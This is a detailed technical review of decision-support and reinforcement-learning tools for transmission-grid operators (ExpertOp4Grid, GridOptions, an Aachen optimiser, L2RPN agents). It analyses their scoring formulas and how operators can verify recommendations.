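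A more basic problem is that the documentation gives two contradictory sort orders for this score. It describes all four sets of scores as sorted in descending order, but its section on reconnection describes the reconnection scores as sorted in ascending order. If one candidate has an angle of 4° and another 20°, ascending order puts the gentle reconnection first and descending order puts the stressful one first. An operator who took the top item could therefore get the worse of the two by the documentation's own criterion. A display should print the angle, with its unit, next to the recommendation so that operators can tell which reconnection is better.

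The score for merging two busbars is θ₂ − θ₁, where θ₁ is the angle of the busbar connected to the loop path and θ₂ is the angle of the other. If these are 2° and 5°, the score is 3, and closing the connection would send power towards the loop path, as intended. If the angles are reversed, the score is −3. A merger with a score of 20 would rate very well, but reconnecting a line across the same 20° would rate badly, because the package rates mergers by the benefit they bring and reconnections by the stress they cause. An operator comparing the two lists would need to know this.

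**Splitting a substation.** A good split keeps the flows that relieve the overload on one busbar and the flows that aggravate it on the other. For a substation upstream of the overload, the score is

score = (*R* − *O*) / *T* × (*R* − *A*)

where *R* is the relieving flow leaving the busbar of interest, *A* is the aggravating flow leaving it, *T* is the total of all relieving and aggravating flows in and out, and *O* is the "other flows". Downstream of the overload, the formula uses the flows entering the busbar. The documentation does not define *O*, but it presumably means everything in *T* except *R*. On that reading, a busbar with 60 MW of relieving outflow and nothing else scores 60/60 × 60, or 60. If the split also leaves a line with 20 MW of aggravating outflow on that busbar, the score falls to 40/80 × 40, or 20. One misplaced line costs two thirds of the score.

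These scores are in different units. A split's score is in megawatts, while a disconnection's score has no unit and cannot exceed 1, so a split that scores 20 is not twenty times as good as a disconnection that scores 1. The package returns four separate lists, which helps avoid such comparisons and may be the reason for separating them. Merging the lists and ranking by raw score would put most splits above every disconnection.

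### Working out the disconnection score

Opening another line can relieve an overload. A line on the constrained path helps feed the overloaded line, so opening it pushes some of that power onto the loop paths. Enough power must move to clear the overload, but not so much that a line on a loop path becomes overloaded instead. The score estimates the range between these limits.

The lower end of the range is

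minimum = (ρ − 1) × *M*

where ρ is the loading of the worst overloaded line, written as a fraction, and *M* is the largest change in flow on the overflow graph. If the overloaded line carries 100 MW at a loading of 110%, removing it moves all 100 MW. The minimum is 0.1 × 100, or 10 MW. (The line's limit is 90.9 MW, so moving 9.1 MW would be enough. The formula errs slightly on the safe side.)

For the upper end, the package looks at every line whose loading rises when the overloaded line is removed, and calculates

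capacity × (1 − loading before) / (loading after − loading before)

The smallest result becomes the maximum. If the critical line has a capacity of 100 MW and its loading would rise from 70% to 120%, the maximum is 100 × 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 MW.

A candidate's position in the range is *x* = (flow moved − 10) / (60 − 10). When *x* is between 0 and 1, the score is *x*²√(1 − *x*) / 0.286. Dividing by 0.286, the curve's maximum, makes the highest possible score 1, which occurs at *x* = 0.8, or 50 MW here. Below the range, the score is −2*x*², and above it, −2(*x* − 1)².

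A disconnection that moves 35 MW has *x* = 0.5. The curve's value is 0.25 × 0.707, or 0.177, and dividing by 0.286 gives a score of 0.62. At 50 MW the score is 1. At 70 MW, *x* is 1.2 and the score is −2 × 0.2², or −0.08. The table also shows the loadings that these amounts would produce on the two lines if flows changed in proportion.

| Flow moved | Score | Loading of the overloaded line | Loading of the critical line on the loop path |
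|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | −0.08 | 110% | 70% |
| 25 MW | 0.26 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 35 MW | 0.62 | 71.5% | 87.5% |
| 50 MW | 1 | 55% | 95% |
| 58.2 MW | 0.62 | 46% | 99% |
| 70 MW | −0.08 | 33% | 105% |

Different situations can have the same score. A disconnection that moves 35 MW leaves comfortable room on both lines, while one that moves 58.2 MW takes the second line to 99%, and both score 0.62. Moving nothing and moving 70 MW both score −0.08, though the first is useless and the second creates a new overload. The output includes the minimum, the maximum and the flow at which the score peaks. According to the documentation, it doesn't include the flow the particular disconnection would move, so an operator would have to get that from the overflow graph.

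The highest-scoring action isn't obviously the best one. Moving 25 MW would leave both lines at 82.5%, the most even result available, but it scores only 0.26. The top-scoring disconnection leaves one line at 55% and the other at 95%. The documentation places the peak score at 80%, near the upper end of the range, without giving a reason. An operator worried about a volatile wind forecast could reasonably prefer to move 25 MW.

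The formula for the maximum may also be wrong for some lines. The documentation doesn't define capacity, but it presumably means the line's thermal limit. For example, a critical line might have a limit of 50 MW instead of 100 MW, with its loading still rising from 70% to 120% when the overloaded line is removed. In a proportional calculation, it would still reach 100% when 60 MW had moved, but the printed formula gives 30 MW. The disconnection that moves 35 MW would then score −0.125 instead of 0.62, although it would overload nothing. If the code matches this reading, the package would rank some good actions too low, and an operator looking at the top of the list couldn't tell.

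### What an operator could catch, and how

Operators who know their grid can learn a lot from the overflow graph, as they can from a rule trace. If the line from A to E is out for repair but the database still lists it as in service, the graph will show power flowing along a path that doesn't exist. Later versions show more information that operators can check. According to the release notes in Safety CLI's *Expertop4grid*, version 0.2.2 can highlight open lines that might be worth reconnecting, and an operator who knows that a crew is working on one of them can rule it out. Version 0.2.3 highlights lines that could approach or exceed their limits, which partly fills the gap in the list of worsened lines.

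But the graph is easy to misread, because its numbers show the effect of removing the overloaded line, not the effect of the recommended action. In the five-substation grid, the graph shows an extra 120 MW on the line from A to E, while the recommended split adds only 20 MW. An operator who thought the action would add 120 MW would expect 300 MW on that line, far above its limit, and would reject a good action. Showing the overflow graph next to the flows after the action would prevent this mistake.

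Operators can test the program's predictions for the chosen action by rerunning it in their own simulator. This matters most for voltages. To save time, the newer package uses full voltage control only when it calculates the starting state, and switches off the voltage control of transformers and shunt equipment when it simulates faults and remedial actions. The simulated voltages are therefore reasonable for the moments just after switching, before transformers have changed their taps, but not for the state the grid later settles into. A simulation with the controls active could show that they would correct a predicted low voltage, or that they would run out of range.

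A setting in the PyPI package lets it fall back to DC load flow when the AC calculation fails, and this deserves more suspicion. Westerbeck and his co-authors suspected that many of the failures in their study were signs of voltage collapse. The DC calculation ignores voltage collapse, so in such a case the resulting flows could look ordinary. A display should mark any result from the DC calculation, and an operator should run a full AC study before acting on it.

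A score of 4 applies only to the overloads present at a single moment. One of ExpertOp4Grid's listed limitations is that the original program considers only the given timestep. If the smaller power station at A raises its output from 100 MW to 115 MW an hour after the split, all of that power must go through B and C, and the loading there climbs to 105%. Losing the line from A to E would be much worse, because the 200 MW power station would no longer have any connection to the city. Jeanson and colleagues designed their optimisation method to account for this kind of lost connection, which can black out part of the grid. An operator can find the danger by simulating the next fault, but nothing in the table prompts them to.

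The original program also accepts only one overloaded line at a time. If two lines are overloaded, the user has to run it twice and may get two actions that each score 3. Neither run simulates the two actions together. An operator should simulate them together, because two splits that work separately can interfere with each other. This could be done in a minute or so.

Missing options are the hardest fault to detect. The newer package can consider only the actions in its file, and its filters then remove some of those. If the largest change on the overflow graph is 120 MW, the 10% threshold excludes any reconnection on a path with less than 12 MW. Two open lines on paths with 11 MW each would therefore be excluded, even if closing both would clear the overload. One of the grids in the Elia Group study needed a combination of changes.

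People set these thresholds by hand. The original program has seven numerical constants in its configuration file besides the ordinary settings, and the agent version lets the user limit the number of simulations for each overload. A tighter limit gives a faster answer and a shorter table. An operator could not tell from the table whether an eleventh topology was missing because it was hopeless or because the program stopped at ten. As with SPARSE, the program does not explain why it did not choose something else. *Getting Started* describes how to force the program to examine a particular substation, but this requires editing the code. A box on the screen where the operator could enter "substation 7" and see its best score would be more useful than another column of figures.

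### Evidence of performance and use

The case of line 9 shows that the program can solve an overload on a small test grid. The documentation of the two packages gives no success rate over a large set of overloads, no comparison with the actions operators chose in the same situations, and no figure for how often simulation confirms a high score from the graph. L2RPN Baselines includes the agent version among the programs developers can compare with learned agents, but its description gives no results.

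The developers seem to have continued working on the system and moved beyond test grids to realistic data. Version 0.2.1 of the original program revised how it finds constrained and loop paths so that it would work on real grids, and added tests for this. The program had reached version 0.3.0 on PyPI. The example in the newer package's documentation uses a snapshot from 28 August 2024 and names two lines to take out of service. None of these works reports a trial in RTE's control rooms, and this development is not evidence that anyone has used the system there.

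RTE has also worked on other assistants, whose results don't apply to ExpertOp4Grid. *Grid2Onto* (Amdouni, Khouadjia and colleagues, 2023) describes one that searches a database of past situations. An alarm tells the operator about an overload, a plot shows the line in red with its loading, and the operator can ask for a list of recommended actions. One intended use is to find similar past situations to help the operator "get 'trust'". The team demonstrated the assistant with a simulator and reports that industrial experts validated its recommendations.

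A precedent is a weaker check than an overflow graph. The database query printed in the paper returns the line, its loading and the action taken for a similar past overload, but not what happened next. Even if the action worked, the grid may have been connected differently that day. The example could therefore reassure an operator without showing whether the action would work now.

ExpertOp4Grid gives operators considerably more to examine than that, but nobody can tell from reading the method whether they would examine it. To test this, researchers could show operators two disconnections that both have a disconnection score of 0.62, one moving 35 MW and the other 58.2 MW, with a wind forecast likely to add a few megawatts to the critical line. Operators who check the flows should reject the second one, while those who go by the score will have no reason to prefer either.

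## TenneT's GridOptions tool, which offers several strategies to compare and edit

GridOptions proposes strategies to operators at the Dutch TSO TenneT, who check each evening whether the grid will stay secure throughout the next day. Each strategy sets out a topology for every time step of that day, because a topology that works at noon may cause an overload at six o'clock, and every change of topology takes effort. RTE's original program, by contrast, looks for an action that clears one overload at one moment.

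*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the tool's first version. It covers part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where land is cheap and solar parks are multiplying, so operators see flow patterns they have little experience of. The tool can only reconfigure substations, not open lines or propose redispatch. Operators do their analysis the evening before, so they can wait about an hour for results.

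### From every topology to about 25 strategies

The area has nine controllable substations. A switch called a busbar coupler joins a substation's busbars, and opening it splits the substation. GridOptions allows at most three open couplers and requires at least two branches (lines or transformers) on each busbar of a split substation. If each substation could split in ten ways, there would be 87,691 permitted topologies: one with every coupler closed, 90 with one open, 3,600 with two and 84,000 with three. A computer can test all of these, but choosing freely among them for each of 24 hours would give more than 10^118 strategies, so the tool has to search the strategies selectively.

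It first runs a DC load flow for every permitted topology at every time step, both with the grid intact (N-0) and after each possible fault (N-1). To save time, it uses distribution factors to adjust an existing result when a line fails or a substation splits, instead of solving the whole grid again. It also discards any topology in which a single fault would cut off part of the grid. It would therefore have discarded the split at substation A in the five-substation example, where losing one line disconnected a 200 MW power station from the city.

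Too many results remain, so a filter called Tetris selection keeps the topologies that stay within limits for longest. It picks the longest-lasting one first, then finds the time step that the fewest selected topologies cover and adds the longest-lasting topology available there. It repeats this second step until every time step has a minimum number of choices. Suppose topology P works all day except from 12:00 to 15:00, Q works from 10:00 to 18:00, and R works only from 12:00 to 13:00 but with much lower loadings than Q. The filter picks P, then adds Q to cover the gap. It may never add R, even though R gives the largest safety margin at noon. This suits operators, who prefer stable topologies, but they won't see on their screens that R existed.

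Next, the program builds a graph in which each node is a topology at a particular time step. Moving from one node to the next has a cost, which is a weighted sum of five objectives:

- the loading with the grid intact
- the loading after the worst fault
- the number of times at which the topology changes
- the number of open couplers
- the amount of switching needed for each change

Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a graph, then returns the strategy with the lowest weighted total. Since there is no correct set of weights, the program draws many sets at random and keeps the best few strategies for each. It also adds every topology that could stay in place all day.

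Ranking strategies by a weighted sum can exclude a good compromise from first place, whatever the weights. In a simplified example, the sum counts only the day's highest loading and the number of changes, and the lowest total ranks first. Strategy A reaches 98% with no changes, B reaches 90% with one, and C reaches 78% with two. If each percentage point adds *a* and each change adds *b*, the totals are 98*a*, 90*a* + *b* and 78*a* + 2*b*. B ranks above A only if *b* is less than 8*a*, and above C only if *b* is more than 12*a*. No weights satisfy both conditions, so B never ranks first, although many operators might like a 90% loading for a single change. Keeping several strategies for each set of weights means B may still appear as a runner-up.

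*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* found plans of this kind for the TenneT grid that an evolutionary search had missed. The plans removed all DC overloads with few changes. The paper's exact method treats consecutive hours with the same topology as one block. With at most three changes in a 24-hour day, there are only 2,048 ways to place them. Once the load flows were ready, the method listed every best trade-off for a highly congested day in under three minutes. The study didn't compare its results with those of GridOptions, so it's unclear whether GridOptions misses the same plans.

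The last part of the search reduces the strategies to a number an operator can read. The program puts strategies that use the same topologies in one cluster, whatever their timing, and groups the clusters by the substations they affect. From each group it takes the best strategy on each objective, the best on average, and a few with the fewest changes. There are usually four or five groups, which gives 20 to 30 strategies. Because of this grouping, an operator who can't use one substation tomorrow will probably find an alternative elsewhere.

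These strategies then go through an AC load flow in PowerFactory, the commercial simulator TenneT uses in its operations. The results that operators see come from this check, which covers both the intact grid and the possible faults.

### The version operators received, and its results

The first deployment uses a fixed shortlist of strategies, although the pipeline could produce a new set every evening. The nightly calculations took too long, and the developers were concerned that unfamiliar strategies every day would overwhelm operators, who have to understand a strategy thoroughly before they apply it. The search instead runs offline on many past days, and the developers update the list perhaps once a month, after evaluating new strategies with the operators. For each new day, the tool runs only the AC load flow on the listed strategies and displays the results.

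A fixed list helps operators check the tool, because they learn what each strategy normally does and may notice when its loadings look strange. The tool also avoids the main weakness of the old capacitor rule, because it calculates each strategy's predicted effect afresh. But a fixed list makes the search less complete. If tomorrow's best strategy isn't on this month's list, the operator can't learn this from the tool.

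Faster software would remove one of the two reasons for the fixed list, but operators would still need as much time as before to understand a new strategy. According to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026), TenneT now has an in-house analysis platform that runs standard security processes at least ten times faster.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. If that is a relative reduction, a line at 115% would fall to between 92% and 103.5%, which may or may not remove the overload. On one example day, changing two substations in the morning removed the overloads at every time step but one. The filter keeps only topologies that stay within limits in the DC calculation, so the remaining overload presumably either appeared in the AC recheck or arose because a strategy from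 the fixed list didn't quite suit that day.

The results are promising but limited. The developers also found a significant improvement over the strategies operators often consider, but they give no figures for this and left the analysis of a large set of congested days to a later article. The 10–20% figure appears to come from calculated loadings, not from measurements taken after operators had switched.

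### The screens, in the order operators use them

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) records how operators work through the dashboard. An operator first chooses the day and the version of the data. This is the only action that changes the data behind all the later screens. If the operator picks an outdated version, those screens will all be out of date but consistent with one another.

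The operator then looks at the strategy table, starting with the default strategy, in which every coupler stays closed. Operators prefer this one whenever it is feasible. For each time step, the table gives the highest N-1 and N-0 loadings, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers, with yellow and red marking high loadings. If the default has red hours, the operator opens a second table to see which elements are overloaded and by how much. Only after this does the operator add other strategies to the first table. An invented and shortened version might look like this:

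| Strategy | Highest N-1 loading at 08:00 | At 12:00 | At 16:00 | Substations to change | Open couplers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 84% | 112% | 97% | 0 | 0 |
| X | 79% | 93% | 88% | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 81% | 97% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

The operator can see that the default fails at noon, and that X gives four more points of margin than Y but requires one more substation change. This is an improvement over a single recommendation to use X. Westerbeck and colleagues had expected operators to prefer a simpler solution when the difference was small, and the tool lets them choose it.

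The table shows only the highest loading, though, so Y might have one line at 97% or six. To find out, the operator opens the *table of element loadings* for Y and checks the N-1 results for noon. As with RTE's overflow graph, local knowledge is most useful here, because the operator may recognise a line that is actually out for repair.

The last screen is a *drawing of each substation* that shows which switches would change. It uses the same graphical design as TenneT's energy management system, which operators already know. Operators sometimes skip it because they remember the switching actions from earlier days. That is reasonable when nothing has changed, but the drawing is where an operator would be most likely to recognise a switch that a crew is working on today. The developers also planned for the interface to mark equipment that operators can't switch remotely, which the search doesn't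 yet exclude.

These screens give operators little help with voltages. The developers list voltage and phase-angle deviations as possible future objectives, and say that including them would make operators more confident that they can switch a coupler. A strategy could therefore have excellent loadings and still be impossible to carry out, so operators have to check whether it is feasible in another tool.

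### The argument for evaluative AI

TenneT's researchers describe GridOptions as a form of "evaluative AI", an idea from Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Miller argues that most decision-support programs recommend one answer and explain why it is right. Users tend to fixate on that answer or dismiss it, and the explanation does little to help them find out whether it is wrong. Even an explanation that compares the answer with an alternative usually covers only why the alternative is worse.

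Miller's proposal draws on research that found experts use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each one. Miller therefore proposes that a program can filter out unlikely options, but should give evidence for and against any option the user wants to consider and explain the trade-off between any two. Miller expects this to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, because the program doesn't give a single recommendation to follow or reject.

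Miller cites Rudolph's research on trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that showing operators 25 strategies matters less than showing them the problems with the one they prefer.

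GridOptions does only part of what Miller proposes. It lets operators compare strategies, and its red hours and switching counts are evidence against some of them. But operators can't enter their own idea and ask for evidence on it. The developers list interactive load-flow calculations as a future extension. For now, an operator whose idea isn't on the shortlist has to test it in a different program.

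Miller also acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence as well, and that weighing evidence takes more mental effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, similarly warns that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Miller's approach is meant for infrequent, important decisions where the user has time to explore. The evening security analysis fits these conditions fairly well, but responding to an unexpected overload does not.

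### The evidence, and the problem of shared data

Viebahn and colleagues state that GridOptions reduces over-reliance and under-reliance, and TenneT repeats the claim in later work. The claim is an inference from the tool's design, since the user evaluation didn't measure either kind of reliance and included no strategies that the researchers had deliberately made worse.

Some experimental support comes from a very different task. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) asked members of the public to judge whether a house's price would be low, medium or high. One group saw a program's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw that evidence but not the prediction. The third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, also without a prediction.

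The evidence was a number for each feature of the house:

weight of evidence = log [ *P*(feature | this price) / *P*(feature | another price) ]

If 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction but only 20% of the others do, excellent construction has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A feature that is more common among the other houses has a negative weight.

People who saw the evidence for all three prices made more accurate decisions than those who saw the prediction, and relied less on the program when it was wrong. They also rejected correct predictions slightly more often. The experiment compared the two approaches directly, so it is evidence for Miller's argument. However, only one of the three prices was correct for each house, whereas an operator has to choose among many strategies with different advantages.

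Participants who saw all the evidence also focused on it more than on their own background knowledge, which is a more worrying finding for control rooms. This focus may help someone who knows little about house prices, but operators need their background knowledge to catch wrong inputs. A well-designed comparison may make them less likely to use that knowledge by keeping their attention on the table.

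The strategies in GridOptions all use the same forecast and the same grid model. Suppose the solar forecast for noon is too low, and the true flows are 10% higher throughout the area. The default would reach 123% instead of 112%, X would reach 102% instead of 93%, and Y would reach 107% instead of 97%. Their ranking would stay the same, but all three would overload the grid. Comparing the strategies would not reveal this, though it would show the operator that X has more margin than Y, which is useful if they already doubt the forecast.

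The AC recheck can't detect a wrong forecast either, because it uses the same forecast. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that day-ahead data is usually flawed, and propose testing strategies afterwards on real-time snapshots with a different load-flow program. Those tests would show which strategies tend to work less well than expected, but too late to help on the day in question.

In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) describes observing a forecast error in TenneT's control room. The loading on a branch rose to 110%, although the forecast had shown no congestion there. It then reached 120%, and the operator tested two ways of rerouting the power and judged both inadequate. A day-ahead comparison based on that forecast would have given no reason to address the branch.

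Operators cross-check their tools, as Koster also found. But GridOptions gets its data from PowerFactory, so agreement between the two is only weak evidence that the forecast is accurate.

### The Aachen prototype, where operators can change the answer

A prototype from RWTH Aachen University in Germany goes further than GridOptions by letting users edit a solution and run the optimiser again. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of 14 constraints on topological actions. The optimiser, a mixed-integer linear program, can include only four of them directly.

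| Type | The optimiser can include directly | The optimiser can't include directly |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Current and voltage limits, before and after faults; the same limits in neighbouring and lower-voltage grids; keeping the grid connected | Short-circuit current limits; system stability |
| Operational | Planned equipment outages | Equipment wear; effort of validating an action; effort of carrying it out; compatibility with later planned actions; staff availability; switching sequence; requirements for restoring the grid after a blackout; service life of switches |

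Some of the other ten are preferences with no sharp limit, and some depend on complicated rules or on data that planners don't have readily available. An operator who sees this table knows what the optimiser hasn't taken into account. With most recommenders, operators have to work that out themselves, so a version of the table would be worth showing on screen.

The prototype lets the user confirm and lock an action, forbid it, edit it or add another. Before rerunning the optimiser, the user can set each time step to one of three modes. In *static* mode the topology stays fixed, in *selective* mode the optimiser chooses from a list the user has approved, and in *full* mode it can use any topology in the original set. The program reuses most of its earlier calculations, which makes repeated runs much faster.

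These functions help an operator answer "why not?" questions, which was difficult with SPARSE or ExpertOp4Grid. Suppose the optimiser recommends splitting a substation where no crew is available. The operator can forbid the split and run the optimiser again. If the cost hardly changes, the split wasn't important, but if it doubles, it may be worth finding a crew. This tests the optimiser's choice well but doesn't test its data, because the new run uses the same inputs.

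The researchers demonstrated the method on a 120-bus model of the German transmission grid as expected in 2037. Over 12 hours in December, adding topological actions reduced the optimiser's objective by 47.3%. The objective consists mainly of redispatch costs, with a penalty for curtailing renewable power. But the solution needed 76 topological actions in those 12 hours, and the researchers didn't expect operators to accept it.

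Much of the switching was unnecessary. From the sixth hour, the optimiser kept alternating between topologies 28 and 46. The researchers suspected that the two had similar effects, so they fixed each in turn from the sixth hour onwards and reran the optimiser. The objective rose by at most 0.5%, and topology 46 was slightly better. They then extended topology 46 to the fifth hour and used topology 48 for the first three, after which they edited topology 48 so that one of its substations had the same layout as in the other topologies.

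The edited schedule needed 10 topological actions instead of 76, and its objective was only 0.2% worse than in the first solution. On a scale where the cost without topological actions is 100, the optimiser's solution cost 52.7 and the edited schedule just under 53. The edited version of topology 48 wasn't among the topologies the optimiser could choose from, so a person had found a good option outside the search. A display that only lets people accept or reject recommendations would have prevented this.

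An optimiser's best answer can be a bad recommendation. In this case, the objective left out switching effort, so the optimiser made dozens of changes for almost no benefit. GridOptions avoids the most extreme cases by including the number of changes among its objectives. That number only roughly measures the work involved, since it doesn't account for whether a crew is free or how long an action takes to validate.

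Gardner and colleagues demonstrated the tool but did not trial it with operators. They report no decision times and no test of whether users would notice a bad action. The prototype shows loadings and voltages for the intact grid, but it can't yet display the flows after the worst fault or the short-circuit currents, which such a test would need. A user could edit a substation, see normal flows and miss a short-circuit problem the edit caused. Good displays matter more when users can edit a solution, because users can then introduce errors as well as find them.

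### How much checking there is time for

TenneT is considering similar editing functions for GridOptions. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators to think aloud in two control-room sessions. They found that decisions depended heavily on the time available and the uncertainty of the forecast, and that these tend to decrease together. They used these findings to design three ways for operators and a future version of the tool to work together.

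The *day-ahead* pattern deals most directly with the problem of shared data. The program shows four forecasts, and the operator picks two that differ in where and how badly the grid is congested. It then searches for strategies for each forecast, and the operator asks it to test each set against the other forecast. An invented example shows the value of that step:

| Strategy | Highest loading in forecast 1 | Highest loading in forecast 2 |
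|---|---|---|
| A, the best for forecast 1 | 88% | 109% |
| B, the best for forecast 2 | 104% | 91% |
| C | 95% | 96% |

An operator would choose A after seeing only the first forecast and B after seeing only the second, but only C works under both. This test doesn't help if all the forecasts are wrong in the same direction or if the grid model is wrong. Still, GridOptions is the only one of these designs in which comparing strategies also tests the data. Since a day remains, the operator can wait and see whether the plan stays effective.

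In the *intraday* pattern, the operator builds a plan in stages. They notice that one substation configuration appears in most of the effective strategies, fix it in the plan, and ask for the best second change. If some congestion remains, they fix both and ask for a third. The operator needs to make the later changes only if conditions get worse. The program then repeats the calculation as forecasts change and alerts the operator when the plan reaches its limits.

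In the first step of this pattern, the strategies may agree only because they share a forecast. An operator who has tested them on a second forecast has a much better reason to fix that configuration.

The *real-time* pattern begins with an unplanned outage that has caused a serious overload. The operator looks at existing plans for that outage and checks them with the latest data. Since one element has already failed, this check is an N-2 study, which tests whether the grid could withstand a second failure. The operator limits the calculation to one region and less than five minutes, looks at the results and chooses a plan. Measurements largely replace forecasts, so input errors should be less common. But the search covers less, and the sequence has no separate step for examining the substation drawing or trying different inputs.

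Operators' behavior under pressure suggests that they wouldn't add those steps themselves. Koster observed that during serious congestion they sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loading and had no time to explore other information until the emergency was over. His observations covered just two half-shifts, but they fit Miller's warning that evaluative AI needs time. The plans that operators prepare in advance are therefore especially important, but operators have the most time to check them when the forecasts are least reliable.

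## Reinforcement-learning agents: simulated consequences, alarms and feature attributions

An operator facing an unexpected overload can't wait an hour for a search like the one in GridOptions. Reinforcement learning does most of the computing beforehand. A program called an agent trains on a simulated grid, often for months or years of simulated time, until it has a policy, which is a function that maps the state of the grid to an action almost instantly.

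The agent's policy is usually a neural network, so it has no rules for an operator to trace. To try to make up for this, some developers simulate the effects of the proposed action, and some have the agent raise an alarm when it is likely to fail. Others calculate which inputs influenced the choice, or copy the policy into a readable decision tree.

### How an agent learns remedial actions

Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, set out the usual method. Every five minutes, the agent receives the *state* of the grid, a long list of numbers such as power injections. It chooses an *action*, which can be topological or redispatch, and the simulator returns the next state and a *reward*. Their reward is

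reward = 1.0 × survival + 0.5 × overload + 0.5 × cost

The survival term adds a constant for each step the grid keeps running. The overload term lies between −1 and 1, rising with spare line capacity and falling with overloads and disconnected lines. The cost term lies between −1 and 0 and penalises redispatch and energy losses.

Suppose the survival term is 1 and the overload and cost terms are each weighted by 0.5. A redispatch with an overload term of 0.6 and a cost term of −0.4 earns 1 + 0.3 − 0.2, or 1.1. A switching action costs nothing but leaves less spare capacity, so its overload term is 0.4 and it earns 1.2. If later rewards are the same, training will favour switching. None of the three terms measures short-circuit current or whether a crew is free, so the reward doesn't train the agent to account for either. Operators could learn a lot about what a recommender ignores by seeing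 its reward formula.

Agents are trained to maximize total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* multiplies a reward by 0.99 for each five-minute step of delay, so a reward an hour away counts for 89% of an immediate one, and a reward a day away for about 6%. The agent therefore has little incentive to prepare for the next day's evening peak.

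Most of these agents perform the task set by RTE's Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. The agents run in Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator, which calculates each new state with an AC load flow. In the 2021 edition, an agent could reconfigure only one substation at a time and had to wait before acting on the same equipment again. A line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically. A simulated opponent also disconnected a line roughly once a day, for two to eight hours. The run ended as soon as any customer lost supply. Agents could simulate an action before taking it, but they had no information about what the opponent would do next.

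This simulation improves the agents' performance. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) report in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* that four of the top five entries on each track of the 2020 competition combined machine learning with simulation. They also measured the benefit, using a network that imitated rule-based agents on a 14-substation grid. The network alone kept the grid running to the end of the day on 86.3% of days with two random outages. Verifying its actions by simulation raised this to 89.6%, and adding a search that simulates every permitted action raised it to 93.8%.

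One of their rule-based agents chose whichever action gave the lowest current loading, and another also considered the loss of further lines. With every line in service, the first completed 99.7% of days and the second 100%. With random outages, they completed 81.8% and 92.4%. Tests with every line in service can therefore hide the weakness of a recommender that ignores N-1 security.

### A competition winner as an assistant

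The Austrian company enliteAI won the 2022 competition and then adapted its agent for use by people. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, describe how the assistant works:

1. A monitoring program watches the grid for outages and for lines that are about to exceed their limits.
2. When it finds a problem, the agent starts a tree search. The learned policy suggests promising actions, and the program simulates them and the actions that could follow.
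3. The operator receives a ranked list of the best candidates, and can test each one in a load-flow simulation. The assistant also takes account of N-1 security after the action.
4. The operator confirms one candidate. The program applies it and resumes monitoring.

The assistant produces its recommendations in under three seconds, so the operator can spend nearly all the available time checking them. On the competition grid, the agent's survival rate was 82%, compared with 75% for redispatch alone, and it cut redispatch costs by 60%. The developers expect smaller savings on a real grid, partly because operators would not take switching actions that achieve little.

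The load-flow test is a weak check because the tree search has already simulated these actions with the same forecast and grid model. The N-1 analysis is more useful because it tests for line overloads that a further fault would cause, whereas the reward used in training was based only on overloads that occurred.

Fuxjäger and colleagues also tested what happens when the forecast is wrong. They had the agent make plans using only topological actions, then ran the plans in four altered futures. Wind output was 10% higher everywhere in one and 10% lower everywhere in another. In the other two, it was 25% higher on one side of the grid and 25% lower on the other. In more than three quarters of cases, the plan still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. But a small share of the actions made matters much worse, causing overloads that the developers call "potentially disastrous".

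An operator needs to catch these actions, and testing candidates against a second forecast, as in the day-ahead design for GridOptions, could expose them. The developers were considering a sensitivity module for the assistant, which would be more useful than a longer list of candidates.

For day-ahead planning, they added a setting that controls how strongly the agent prefers switching to redispatch. They tested it on 246 congested days:

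| Preference for switching | Remaining overload | Switching | Redispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 2.8% | 95.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 56.6% | 20.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 84.6% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

Remaining overload is measured relative to doing nothing, switching relative to the switching-only plan, and redispatch relative to the redispatch-only plan. Moving the setting from 0.25 to 0.5 removes most of the redispatch, while moving it from 0 to 0.25 changes very little. Operators couldn't guess this from the setting alone, so they would need to see the resulting plans side by side, as in GridOptions. The evaluation used only simulations, with no trial by operators.

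### RTE's proposal for an assistant

RTE had published its own proposal for such an assistant in 2020, written by Marot and colleagues. Operators currently watch dozens of screens and work out which alarms belong together. The proposal would replace this with "hypervision", a single interface organised around tasks. For each task, it shows the problem, its priority, the time left to solve it, and suggested actions with their expected effectiveness. Operators can add and reorder tasks.

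To help operators catch errors, the assistant should also give the probable cause of any uncertainty and report how the grid changed after each action. Operators who regularly see predictions alongside outcomes can learn where a recommender tends to fail, which they cannot learn from explanations shown in advance.

The proposal uses psychology's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. It assigns intuitive thinking to the assistant and deliberate thinking to the operator. But according to the proposal, people mostly accept their first intuition with little further thought. If operators treat the assistant's suggestions the same way, they'll seldom deliberate unless something prompts them to.

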